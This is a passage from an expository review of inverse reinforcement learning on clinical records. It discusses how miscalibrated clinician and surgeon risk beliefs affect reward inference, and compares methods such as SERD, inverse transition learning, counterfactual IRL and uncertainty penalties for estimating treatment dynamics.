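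The implied benefits of treating blood pressure and cholesterol then fall within the range that the evidence supports. The implied benefit of warfarin is still at least 2.5 times too high, and that of the bisphosphonate at least ten times too high, mainly because the clinicians overestimated the risk of a stroke or fracture without treatment. Depending on the drug, 38% to 54% of the clinicians gave a figure above the largest relative reduction that the evidence supports, which is too high however the answer is interpreted.

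An analyst who wanted to enter the typical clinician's belief about warfarin could therefore justify 50 points or 2.5 points from the same survey.

Treadwell, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, removed much of this ambiguity. They explained absolute risk to 443 general practitioners in the UK and asked about 13 treatments in terms of people, for example how many of 100 similar patients would avoid a stroke if all of them took the treatment for five years. The correct answers averaged 2.9 percentage points, and the GPs' answers were off by an average of 17.5 points. 23% of their answers came within 3 points of the correct figure, and 88% were too high.

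The scale explains part of this imbalance, since it leaves much more room for guesses above 2.9 than below it. In addition, 65% of the doctors reported low or very low confidence in their answers, so these answers may not reflect what they expect when they prescribe.

The general practitioners overestimated harms as well as benefits. If a doctor exaggerates both by the same factor, an analyst using the correct figures will still correctly infer how the doctor weighs benefits against harms. But the analyst will underestimate the relative weight the doctor gives to other burdens, such as taking a daily pill.

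Other clinicians have made less balanced errors. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2017), in *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, reviewed 48 studies of 13,011 clinicians, 20 of them about treatments and the rest about imaging and screening. Most participants estimated the benefit correctly for only 3 of 28 outcomes, and the harm for 9 of 69. Some studies also recorded the direction of the errors:

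| | Most participants overestimated | Most participants underestimated | Outcomes with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Harm | 3 | 20 | 58 |

Overestimating benefit and underestimating harm both make treatment look better than it is, so an analyst using the correct figures would conclude that these clinicians like treating for its own sake. But for more than half of the outcomes, neither error had a majority, so no single adjustment would correct for clinicians' beliefs in general.

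Morgan and colleagues also asked how often the clinicians recommended each treatment to similar patients in their own practice. Clinicians who expected more benefit from a drug recommended it more often, and this held for all four drugs. Those who put warfarin's benefit near 1% recommended it to about 35% of such patients, while those who gave the median answer of 50% recommended it to about 60%. An analyst who assumed they all expected the same benefit would mistake this difference in expectations for a difference in values.

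The link between stated benefit and treatment is only a correlation (0.46 for warfarin), and the clinicians reported their own habits. A clinician who already prescribes warfarin often may give a high estimate of its benefit to justify prescribing it. A fifty-fold difference in stated benefit also went with less than a doubling of treatment, and that gap in treatment would probably be much larger if clinicians acted on the numbers they stated.

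### Discrimination and calibration

Studies of surgeons usually score predictions on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

Suppose half of the patients having an operation face a 2% risk of dying and the other half face 10%. Surgeon A estimates the risks at 4% and 20%, which ranks the patients correctly but doubles every risk. Surgeon B estimates 6% for everyone, which matches the overall death rate but doesn't distinguish the high-risk patients from the low-risk ones.

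The usual measure of discrimination is the C-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Surgeon B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. Surgeon A scores 0.68. A surgeon who stated the true risks of 2% and 10% would score the same, because chance decides which patients in each group die, so a surgeon with a modest C-statistic may still have perfectly accurate beliefs.

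A common measure of calibration is the average prediction divided by the actual rate. Surgeon A scores 2, because A's predictions average twice the actual rate, and Surgeon B scores 1, which is perfect on this measure.

If an analyst only wants to predict which patients a surgeon will operate on, good discrimination can be enough, because the inferred reward will compensate for Surgeon A's doubled risk estimates. An analyst who wants to know what the surgeon values, or to plan treatment with the inferred reward, also needs calibration. Otherwise Surgeon A will seem to mind a death twice as much as they do. Calibration on average is not enough, because Surgeon B has no reason to treat the two groups differently, so an analyst who knows the true risks would think that Surgeon B doesn't mind deaths at all.

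### Deaths and complications after surgery

Two reviews cover surgeons' predictions, and they include many of the same studies. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) covered 27 studies and 20,898 patients. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) covered 34 studies and 33,657 patients. In most of the studies, surgeons assessed real patients shortly before or after an operation, and researchers then recorded what happened.

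In predicting deaths, most surgeons resemble Surgeon A. Surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die. The C-statistic for deaths soon after surgery ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 in the eight studies for which Yang and colleagues report one, though scoring tools usually did slightly better. The surgeons' calibration was worse. In five of the six studies that allowed the calculation, their average prediction was between 1.5 and 2.2 times the actual death rate. The sixth used only 30 written cases.

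Surgeons may overestimate deaths partly because they aren't always given a time frame. In the largest study of deaths, which followed 5,099 heart surgery patients, surgeons gave a single estimate with no stated time frame. It averaged 5.6%, which was too high for the first 30 days, when 3.3% of the patients died, but too low for one year (7%) and far too low for five years (19%). However, a vague time frame can't explain the errors in a study of leg amputations, where surgeons gave separate estimates for 30 days and one year, and the consultants still overestimated deaths by 81% and 24%.

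Surgeons may also state a higher risk than they believe. Yang and colleagues suggest that some add a safety margin, and Dilaver and colleagues mention that surgeons may prefer patients to do better than expected. If so, the stated risk would be a poor measure of the belief the surgeon acted on.

Predictions of complications were less consistently pessimistic than predictions of death. For complications in general, surgeons overestimated the rate in some studies and underestimated it in others, and the C-statistics in the later review were lower, from 0.64 to 0.78. In two studies, surgeons predicted whether a newly made join in the bowel would leak. They predicted about half as many leaks as occurred, and their predictions were no better than chance. Selection probably contributes to this result, because surgeons would rarely make a join they expected to leak.

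Dilaver and colleagues report C-statistics from 0.51 to 0.75 for predictions of long-term outcomes. Several studies of spinal, orthopaedic and brain surgery found that surgeons expected more improvement in pain, function or satisfaction than patients experienced. Surgeons as a group therefore seem to overestimate both the risk of death and the benefits of surgery, and these errors push the decision to operate in opposite directions.

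Intensive care physicians may be better calibrated on deaths than surgeons. In a study by Radtke and colleagues, cited by Dilaver and colleagues, intensive care physicians predicted deaths as well as scoring tools did, and their estimates were either accurate or slightly too low. This is encouraging for IRL studies of sepsis, but predicting who will die under usual care is easier than predicting how a different dose would change the outcome.

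### Predicting the difference an operation makes

A surgeon could know the exact risk of death after an operation and still not know what would happen without it. IRL needs both forecasts because the decision to operate depends on the difference between them. The studies that Dilaver and colleagues reviewed include only patients who had surgery, so they don't test what surgeons predict for patients they turn down.

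van de Graaf, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Can even experienced orthopaedic surgeons predict who will benefit from surgery*, came closer to testing the difference. They used a randomised trial that compared exercise therapy with surgery to trim a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. From each treatment group they picked the five patients whose knees had improved most after two years and the five who had improved least or got worse. They gave the 20 written profiles to orthopaedic surgeons and trainees, who chose a treatment for each patient and predicted the result of both treatments. The researchers could check only the prediction for the treatment that the patient had received.

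The 194 people who completed the survey were right 50.0% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. They predicted improvement for 66% of the patients who improved and for 66% of those who didn't. Experienced knee surgeons were about as accurate as the others, at 50.4% against 49.5%.

The surgeons may have predicted badly because the profiles contained little useful information. *An individualized decision between physical therapy or surgery* analysed patient characteristics statistically and also found none that clearly identified who would benefit more from surgery. If nobody can identify those patients, the best available forecast for each patient is the average effect. *Effect of Physical Therapy vs Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy* found no meaningful difference in knee function between the therapy and surgery groups after five years. The surveyed surgeons chose exercise in 78% of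 cases, so an analyst could reasonably assume that most of them knew the average effect, but not that they could predict each patient's benefit.

For emergencies and other uncertain cases, surgeons don't even agree on the average outcome. *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016) asked 767 surgeons to read the same case descriptions and estimate the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating. Even the narrowest range of answers ran from 4% to 100%. Since the patients were identical, most of the surgeons must have been wrong, although differences in skill could explain some of the variation.

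The surgeons' decisions followed their estimates. Those who judged the risk of operating to be high (one standard deviation above the mean) were about 30 percentage points less likely to operate than those who judged it to be low (one below). A similar gap in the expected benefit of *not* operating lowered the chance of surgery by about 33 points. This supports IRL's general model of a decision-maker who weighs the expected results of both options, but it counts against assuming that every surgeon in a dataset has the same expectations.

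### Showing surgeons a risk calculator

If surgeons act on the risks they state, correcting those risks should change what they do. Greg Sacks and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016). Surgeons across the United States read written cases and estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating. One group also saw the output of a risk calculator. That group's risk estimates were more accurate and varied less than those of the other surgeons, but on average the group was no more or less likely to recommend an operation.

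*Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* reports a similar result from another randomised experiment, in which risk data reduced the variation in surgeons' numerical estimates but not in their recommendations. It argues that surgeons act partly on gist, a general impression of how dangerous the situation is. A calculator could change a surgeon's estimate without changing this impression. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the Sacks trial's average, or the risk may have mattered less than the expected benefit in those cases.

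The trial gives IRL researchers a reason not to treat a stated probability as the belief that guides a decision. A risk calculator's output is also a poor substitute for that belief, because few surgeons routinely use one. Pradhan, Dyas and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, surveyed 120 surgeons and trainees in one American health system. Only 21% used online calculators for most or all of their risk estimates, while 73% relied on prior experience that often.

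### Acting well without knowing the numbers

A defender of standard IRL could accept that these errors occur but argue that experts can act correctly on probabilities they can't state correctly. A doctor may choose good doses without being able to say what percentage of patients will recover, just as a cyclist can balance without knowing any mechanics.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives examples of such tacit skill. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Fire commanders could likewise anticipate how a fire would spread or notice that a house was about to collapse.

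This is a good reply to the surveys, because an analyst needs the expectations that guide a doctor's choice, whether or not the doctor can put them into numbers. Some algorithms therefore try to infer beliefs from decisions instead. But if nobody recorded the signs that a nurse used, those signs become another source of confounding. The standard model also assumes that people compare every alternative, whereas the fire commanders usually considered only one plan and imagined how it would work out.

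Tacit skill should improve surgeons' decisions even when it doesn't improve their stated predictions. The knee study tests this on a small scale, because the surgeons also chose a treatment for each patient. They recommended the operation for 22% of the patients who had done best after it and 25% of those who had done worst, so their choices were no better than their predictions. But they were reading profiles on a screen, and a surgeon who examines the knee and talks to the patient may notice more.

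### What experience can teach

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition is trustworthy only when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns. Confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience has to provide immediate and accurate feedback.

Some medical decisions meet these conditions. A doctor who raises the dose of a vasopressor sees the patient's blood pressure respond within minutes, and may adjust doses this way many times a week. Surgeons get equally quick feedback when they handle tissue. In such cases it is reasonable to assume that experienced clinicians' expectations are close to the real dynamics, even if they would do badly in a survey. The two surgical reviews don't test this, because they concern outcomes after the operation, such as deaths, complications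 and recovery.

Preventive drugs are at the other extreme. Suppose warfarin lowers a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%, the largest benefit the evidence supports for the patient in the American survey. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect one stroke a year with the drug and two without it. By chance, the doctor would see no strokes in about 37% of years with the drug and 13% of years without it. The doctor also cannot tell which patient avoided a stroke because of the drug. A doctor would therefore learn very little about the size of the benefit from years of careful practice.

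Operations fall between these extremes. Surgeons usually learn of deaths and complications within weeks, but Dilaver and colleagues note that they don't routinely follow patients beyond a year. In the later review, the two studies with suitable data found worse discrimination for deaths at one year than at 30 days. This is consistent with surgeons learning less from slow feedback, although distant events are also harder for anyone to predict.

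Years of practice don't reliably improve predictions either. In three of the four studies that Yang and colleagues compared, consultants were better than trainees at distinguishing patients who would have the outcome from those who wouldn't. In the earlier review, trainees tended to do better in three of four studies.

Deliberate feedback may work better. In a study by Yang and colleagues, surgeons predicted complications for a set of patients, learned the outcomes and then made predictions for new patients. Their C-statistic rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The new patients' outcomes were probably not much easier to predict, because the C-statistic of a standard scoring tool rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Yang and colleagues caution that just 24 surgeons made 92% of the predictions.

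## Can the dynamics be learned from the same records as the reward?

The dynamics can be partly learned from the same records as the reward. Hospital records show what happened after the treatments doctors gave, so an analyst can estimate those transitions and use them to infer a reward. For treatments doctors avoided, the records show little more than the avoidance itself, which is evidence about a treatment's effects only if the analyst already knows something about what the doctors wanted.

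### Counting first, then inferring

The simplest method is to count transitions, as the AI Clinician's developers did, and then run an IRL algorithm as if the resulting table were the true dynamics.

Economists have long estimated dynamics and preferences from the same data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from repeated decisions. One of its standard methods, published by Hotz and Miller in 1993, first estimates the transition probabilities and the decision-makers' policy from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the analyst can then calculate once how much of each feature the observed policy collects in the long run, and fit the weights without solving a new planning problem for each candidate set of weights. Later versions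 largely remove the effect of noise in the estimated policy, but they still depend on the transition probabilities.

Two-stage methods usually also assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. A single table of transition probabilities, estimated by counting outcomes, can then represent both the beliefs and the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and the surveys of clinicians give reason to doubt it, especially for preventive drugs.

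Even if doctors' beliefs are accurate, counting fails for treatments they never give, because there is nothing to count. A common remedy is to add a small number $\delta$ to every count. With $n$ states, the estimate becomes

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s') + \delta}{C(s,a) + n\delta}$$

For an action that nobody took, both counts are zero, so the formula gives every next state a probability of $1/n$. In the invented intensive care example, the patient becomes stable within the hour with probability 0.4 if the doctor waits. Suppose there is a second drug that doctors never give because it makes most patients worse. The formula gives it a 0.5 probability of stabilising the patient, so it looks better than waiting. Doctors who sometimes wait but never use the second drug then appear to dislike it for some reason other than its effect on the patient.

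More records from the same doctors won't help much because, as Herman and colleagues point out, an expert's demonstrations mostly show good actions in good states.

### Fitting choices and outcomes together

Herman and colleagues' own method, Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD), merges the two stages. It multiplies the two factors introduced earlier, one for each choice and one for each response, over the whole record to get a likelihood, then searches for the reward, beliefs and real dynamics that maximize it. Economists have fitted likelihoods of this form since the 1980s, typically using the same transition probabilities for beliefs and reality.

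SERD starts from the counted table and then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current reward and beliefs.
2. Work out how a small change in each parameter would change the value of each action.
3. Move every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the records more likely.

For the doctors' choices, the direction in step 3 comes from the gradient

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial \theta_i} - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, \frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial \theta_i}$$

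The sum includes actions that the doctor did not take. If a higher estimate of a drug's success rate makes that drug more attractive, it also makes every decision to use something else less likely. Each such decision therefore pulls the estimate down, even if no patient ever received the drug.

Suppose that doctors treat 100 similar patients and assign survival a reward of 10. They give 99 patients the usual dose, which is known to save 80%. One patient gets a high dose and survives, so the observed survival rate on the high dose is 100%. Let $q$ be the true rate. If the doctors are soft-optimal, know $q$, and find both doses equally burdensome, their log-odds of choosing the usual dose are $8 - 10q$. If $q$ were 100%, they would give the high dose to 88% of patients, but they gave it to 1%. The joint likelihood of the choices and outcomes is highest when $q$ is about 36%, which is much more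 believable than 100%.

This improvement disappears if the high dose may carry a burden $c$ of unknown size. The log-odds become $8 - 10q + c$, and for every value of $q$ there is a value of $c$ that predicts the doctors' choices perfectly. The choices then provide no information about $q$, so its estimate depends only on the single survivor. The joint estimate goes back to 100%, with a burden of 6.6, so fitting everything together is no better than counting first.

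A second group of patients does not help either. Cao and colleagues' method compares two sets of dynamics and requires the analyst to know both, but here each new group adds an unknown survival rate along with its equation.

Rawat and Rust point out that a policy leaves much more undetermined when the dynamics are unknown. In a model with 36 states and four treatments, the policy supplies 108 independent numbers. Estimating the reward alone can use all of them, and the transition table adds another 5,040 unknowns. Recorded outcomes determine many of these transition probabilities, but only for treatments that doctors gave reasonably often.

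SERD did well in Herman and colleagues' experiment, where the reward was much more restricted. A simulated agent crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image. Its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The reward had two features, the brightness of the image at each point and whether the agent had reached its goal. No move had a penalty of its own, so a long detour around the forest was evidence that moves there often fail. The transition probabilities were also restricted, with one set for all the forest and another for all the open ground.

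SERD estimated both the transition probabilities and the agent's policy more accurately than a two-stage method given the same demonstrations, and its advantage was largest when there were few demonstrations. When Herman and colleagues applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second landscape, SERD again predicted behaviour better.

They also gave the agent full knowledge of the true dynamics, so its choices were evidence about the real forest, whereas doctors' choices are evidence about what doctors expect. If the analyst lets beliefs and real dynamics differ in the dose example, and again assumes no extra burden, the two factors of the likelihood can be estimated separately. The choices then imply that doctors expect 34% of patients to survive the high dose, while the estimate of real survival stays at 100% because of the one survivor. An analyst interested only in motives could use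 the 34%, but someone planning treatment would still not know the real survival rate.

Herman and colleagues prove that the calculation in step 2 always converges to a single answer for given parameters. They don't prove that the parameters with the highest likelihood are the true ones, and the dose example shows that they may not be. They suggest narrowing the possibilities by fixing any parameters the analyst already knows and estimating only the rest. If a trial had measured survival on the high dose, the analyst could enter that figure and solve for the burden.

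### Starting from a known reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual assumption of IRL by taking the reward as known and using the doctors' choices to improve the transition table. They argue that clinicians can say which outcomes are good, but even experts find it hard to specify how a body will respond to treatment.

Their method, Inverse Transition Learning (ITL), first sorts the treatments in each state into acceptable ones, which clinicians use, and unacceptable ones, which they avoid. Let $Q^*(s,a;T)$ be the long-run value of treatment $a$ under transition table $T$, if the best available treatment follows at every later step. The table has to satisfy two constraints:

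$$Q^*(s,a;T) - Q^*(s,a';T) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{if } a \text{ is acceptable and } a' \text{ is not}$$

$$\big|Q^*(s,a;T) - Q^*(s,a';T)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{if both are acceptable}$$

Every acceptable treatment must be better than every unacceptable one by at least $\varepsilon$, and acceptable treatments must be within $\varepsilon$ of each other. ITL searches for a table that meets these constraints and is as close as possible to the counted one. A Bayesian version samples thousands of tables that meet the constraints to show how much uncertainty remains.

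In the dose example, with $\varepsilon$ set to 1, the high dose could save at most 70% of patients if the usual dose saves 80%. This is a weaker conclusion than SERD's 36%, because ITL uses only that doctors avoid the high dose, not how often they avoid it. Benac and colleagues prefer to ignore the exact frequencies because clinicians often choose among treatments they consider about equally good, so the frequencies may reflect little more than how the data were collected.

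They tested ITL on 1,684 intensive care admissions of patients with hypotension (low blood pressure). Blood pressure, oxygen, consciousness and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) defined 36 states. The treatments were fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. They counted a treatment as acceptable in a state if clinicians gave it there at least 5% of the time. The reward was 60, minus 10 for each level by which oxygen, blood pressure or creatinine was worse than its best.

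Benac and colleagues learned a table with each method, then used it to compute the best treatment in every state. The "entropy method" is a version of Herman and colleagues' approach with the reward supplied. Nobody knows the truly best treatment for these patients, so the clinicians' choices have to serve as the standard.

| Share of states | Counting | Entropy method | ITL | Bayesian ITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
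| Matched the best treatment | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Chose an acceptable treatment | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the second row result from the constraints and are not a finding about patients. The constraints require every acceptable treatment to rank above every unacceptable one, so any table that satisfies them will score 1.00 if the test uses the same list of acceptable treatments.

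The first row is more informative, but the difference between 0.51 and 0.33 amounts to about six of the 36 states. Part of that difference may also follow from the constraints. If clinicians had two acceptable treatments in a typical state, choosing between them at random would match the best one about half the time. Benac and colleagues repeated the test with $\varepsilon$ at 10 and 15 instead of 5, and ITL scored 0.47 and 0.48. The entropy method scored 0.38 and 0.25. It does not use $\varepsilon$, so its scores seem to vary a good deal from run to run.

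The estimated table can be checked directly in a simulation. In a gridworld of 25 cells, ITL's total error in the transition probabilities was 137.05, only 3% lower than the 141.37 for counting, and the entropy method's was 137.62. These tables are still far from the truth, since the largest possible error is 200 if each of the 100 combinations of cell and action can be off by at most 2. The Bayesian version's sampled tables had an average error of 159.36, worse than counting. ITL did better in a set of randomly generated problems, where it reduced the error by about 8%.

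In the gridworld, ITL improved decisions far more than it improved the accuracy of the transition table. In the worst 5% of datasets, planning with the counted table earned an average of −4.7, compared with 109.7 for ITL's table. Small changes to the table were enough to rank the expert's actions first. ITL therefore works well for someone who wants a policy as good as the expert's. But an analyst doing IRL needs to know how much worse the avoided actions are, and ITL's table was hardly more accurate about that than the counted table.

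Benac and colleagues also looked at one state in which clinicians never gave fluids alone. The counted table made every next state equally likely. The entropy method put all the probability on a single next state, which they consider unrealistic. ITL's probabilities were nearly uniform, but slightly higher for states in which blood pressure and kidney function stayed the same or improved. This seems reasonable given how little the records contain about that treatment.

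The larger difficulty is that IRL needs the dynamics to find the reward, but ITL can't estimate the dynamics without being given the reward. If that reward is wrong, the transition table will be wrong too. Suppose doctors avoid vasopressors in some state because the drugs often require a catheter in a large vein, which can cause infection. The hypotension reward has no term for infection, so ITL would have to explain their choice by underestimating how much vasopressors improve blood pressure, oxygen or kidney function. An analyst who then used this table for IRL would find no sign that doctors worry about infection.

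Sport again offers a better case than medicine. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves. The researchers could reasonably assume the reward, because players want to win the game.

In an extension of ITL, Benac and colleagues learn the reward and the dynamics together. Over 20 gridworld datasets, the policies from this version earned an average of 115.37, compared with 115.70 when the true reward was supplied. But the search started from a reward that was 10 at the goal and zero elsewhere, and it favored rewards close to that starting point. The true reward was also 10 at the goal, with penalties for some other cells. The algorithm therefore started with the most important part of the true reward, which an analyst studying doctors' priorities would not have.

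### Putting weights on predicted outcomes

Neither SERD nor ITL corrects for confounding, so both can learn that a treatment is harmful because sicker patients receive it. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, built a correction into IRL. Their method, counterfactual IRL, defines the reward by what a treatment is predicted to do to the patient:

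$$R(h_t, a_t) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{t+1}[a_t] \mid h_t\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the patient's whole recorded history of measurements and treatments, and $Y_{t+1}[a_t]$ stands for the measurements that would follow treatment $a_t$. In cancer treatment, these might be the size of the tumour and the severity of side effects. Both weights would be negative, and a doctor with a larger weight on tumour size treats more aggressively. The method follows the loop of apprenticeship learning:

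1. Train a model on the records to predict the next measurements under any treatment.
2. Choose weights and find the best policy for them. To look further ahead, add the predicted measurements to the patient's history and predict again.
3. Compare the predicted long-run outcomes of this policy with those of the doctors' treatments, adjust the weights and repeat.

Using the full history has an advantage over using a table of states, because a doctor may treat a fever that has lasted three days differently from one that began an hour ago. But step 2 adds only the average prediction to the history. If a drug cures half of patients and harms the other half, the next decision is based on an average condition that matches neither group.

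Step 1 corrects for confounding. One standard technique is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. Among the 200 invented patients in the earlier example, doctors treated 80 of the 100 severe cases and 20 of the 100 mild ones, which made treatment look harmful. With inverse weights, each treated severe patient counts as 1.25 people and each treated mild patient as 5, so each group counts as 100 people. Weighted survival is 77.5% among the treated and 70% among the untreated, the same as in a randomised trial.

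Bica and colleagues pursued the same aim in another way, using a neural network. It summarises each patient's history so that the summary reveals as little as possible about which treatment the doctor chose, then predicts outcomes from the summary.

Both corrections need three assumptions:

- Consistency: the outcome recorded after a treatment is the outcome that the treatment would have had if chosen for any other reason.
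- Overlap: every treatment has some chance of being given to every kind of patient at every step.
- No hidden confounders: the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Overlap fails when doctors never give a treatment to some kind of patient, which is also when counting fails. If they give it very rarely, the assumption technically holds, but one patient might be given the weight of 100 patients. The assumption about hidden confounders is hard to accept for intensive care, where Plečko and colleagues found that ventilation still appeared harmful after they adjusted for recorded severity. In the invented example, an analyst whose records lack severity would give every patient the same weight, and the apparent harm of 15 points would remain.

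Bica and colleagues first tested counterfactual IRL on 10,000 simulated patients, treated by a simulated doctor whose reward weights were −0.3 for tumour size and −0.7 for side effects. Over ten runs, the method came closest to these weights. A version without the correction for confounding recovered the balance between them but varied much more between runs, and a version that also ignored the patients' history failed to recover it. The learned policies matched 81.8%, 77.8% and 62.5% of the doctor's actions, respectively. The simulated doctor decided from the recorded history alone, so there were no hidden confounders to test the method against.

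Bica and colleagues then applied their method to 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. The policy it learned matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the next best method. Body temperature had the largest weight in the inferred reward, followed by white blood cell count. They consider this consistent with clinical practice, since fever and a high white cell count are warning signs of sepsis.

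The result is a plausible explanation of what prompts doctors to prescribe antibiotics, but it is weaker evidence of what they want to achieve. Doctors treat an infection to keep the patient alive, and if they only wanted to lower a fever, they could use paracetamol. Temperature may have a large weight because it is a sign of infection. Bica and colleagues say that the model identifies factors driving the decisions, and they don't assume that doctors make these calculations.

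An 83.4% match doesn't show that the weights are correct either, because errors in the reward and in the predicted effects can cancel out. Bica and colleagues could compare the weights with the true ones only in the simulation.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another approach accepts that the learned model is unreliable in places and discourages the algorithm from using those places. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, do this for the offline setting. They first train several neural networks to predict the next state. They then infer the reward as usual, except that every action carries a penalty $U(s,a)$, a negative number that is larger in size where the networks' predictions are more uncertain:

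$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where it prevents an algorithm from choosing a treatment that looks excellent because three patients happened to do well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a drawback: the resulting policy avoids poorly recorded actions even if they are good. This caution makes sense for planning treatment.

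It is harder to justify as an explanation of what doctors did. In the dose example, the log-odds of the usual dose over the high one are about 4.6. Suppose the learned model predicts 80% survival for both doses but is very uncertain about the high one. The choices then satisfy $4.6 = c - U$, so the inferred burden depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty on the high dose | Inferred burden $c$ | Apparent attitude to the high dose |
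|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | Strong dislike |
| −2 | 2.6 | Some dislike |
| −4.6 | 0 | No preference |
| −10 | −5.4 | Strong liking |

The penalty measures the analyst's uncertainty, but in the equation it serves as the doctors' reason for avoiding the high dose. Doctors may be certain that the high dose is dangerous because of their training or trials that are not in the records. The analyst would infer the right burden if the penalty happened to equal the true loss from the high dose, but has no way to know whether it does.

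Zeng and colleagues support their method with proofs. Let $L$ be the log-likelihood of the expert's actions for a given reward, and $\hat L$ the approximation that the algorithm maximises. They show that

$$|L - \hat L| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\, \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

where $C$ is a constant. The average covers only the states and actions that the expert visits, so the records don't need to cover anything else. From this bound they calculate how much data makes the chosen reward nearly as good as the best one, and for rewards that are weighted sums of features they prove that the algorithm can find it.

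"Best" here means most likely to produce the expert's actions when planning in the learned model with its penalties. If some reward does this perfectly, the proof guarantees a policy close to the expert's, but not a reward close to the expert's, since all four rows of the table predict the doctors' choices equally well. The bound also doesn't limit errors about treatments that doctors never give, and those errors can change the inferred reward without changing the likelihood.

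The experiments used simulated robots that hop, walk or run. With 5,000 expert demonstrations and a large set of other recorded movements, Zeng and colleagues' method scored highest in most tests. For the running robot with the most complete data, it scored 11,231, against 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for direct copying. For the hopping robot, it scored below two competing methods and direct copying when the recorded movements were only moderately skilled. The other movements matter because they showed the consequences of actions that the expert would not take. Hospitals have no exact equivalent, although records from doctors with different habits might serve the purpose.

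More recent methods also penalise what the data don't cover. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) combines the same likelihood approach with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions. *POLAR* (2025) applies penalties to sequences of medical treatments and proves bounds on performance when the records cover only some of the possible treatments. It searches for a good treatment policy rather than inferring what doctors want, so its penalties are easier to defend.

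### Testing what the records can't show

The usual test of a learned model is whether it can predict transitions in records held back from training. In medicine this mostly tests common treatments, for which counting transitions already works fairly well. Comparing the model with a randomised trial is a better test, because trials give treatments to patients whose doctors might not have chosen them. But trials can't test the model on a dose that every doctor considers dangerous, because no ethics committee would approve one.

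Where no trial exists, the analyst can at least check whether a conclusion changes between models that fit equally well. Bayesian ITL provides such models by sampling transition tables. Benac and colleagues measured how much value is lost, on average, by planning with one sampled table when another is true. For the hypotension patients, the loss was 2.49 with their constraints and 10 without them. In their simulations, smaller losses were associated with better decisions. But all the tables are inferred using the same assumed reward, so close agreement among them is not evidence that the reward is right.

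Some predictions don't depend on which explanation is correct. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data. Suppose doctors give the high dose to 1% of patients, and there are two possible explanations. In the first, they expect it to save 34% and see no extra burden. In the second, they expect it to save 80%, the same as the usual dose, but attach a burden of 4.6 to it. If the hospital introduces paperwork that adds a burden of 1, use of the high dose will fall to about 0.4% under both explanations. If a trial instead convinces the doctors that the high dose saves 80%, they will give it to half of their patients under the first explanation and still to 1% under the second.

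## Can learned patient simulators supply the missing dynamics?

Learned patient simulators can supply part of the missing dynamics. They let an analyst try any treatment on a virtual patient thousands of times. But their predictions for treatments that doctors rarely give are extrapolations, and most published tests check how well a simulator predicts what happened under the care patients actually received, not whether those extrapolations are accurate.

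### From records to rollouts

Researchers call these simulators medical world models. They usually build and use one as follows:

1. Turn each patient's record into a sequence of measurements and treatments in time order.
2. Train a neural network to predict the next measurements $s_{t+1}$ from the history so far, $h_t$, and the treatment, $a_t$. Training raises the probability $p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ that the network gives to what actually came next.
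3. To simulate, give the network a patient's history and a chosen treatment, and draw the next state from the predicted probabilities.
4. Add that state to the history, choose another treatment and repeat.

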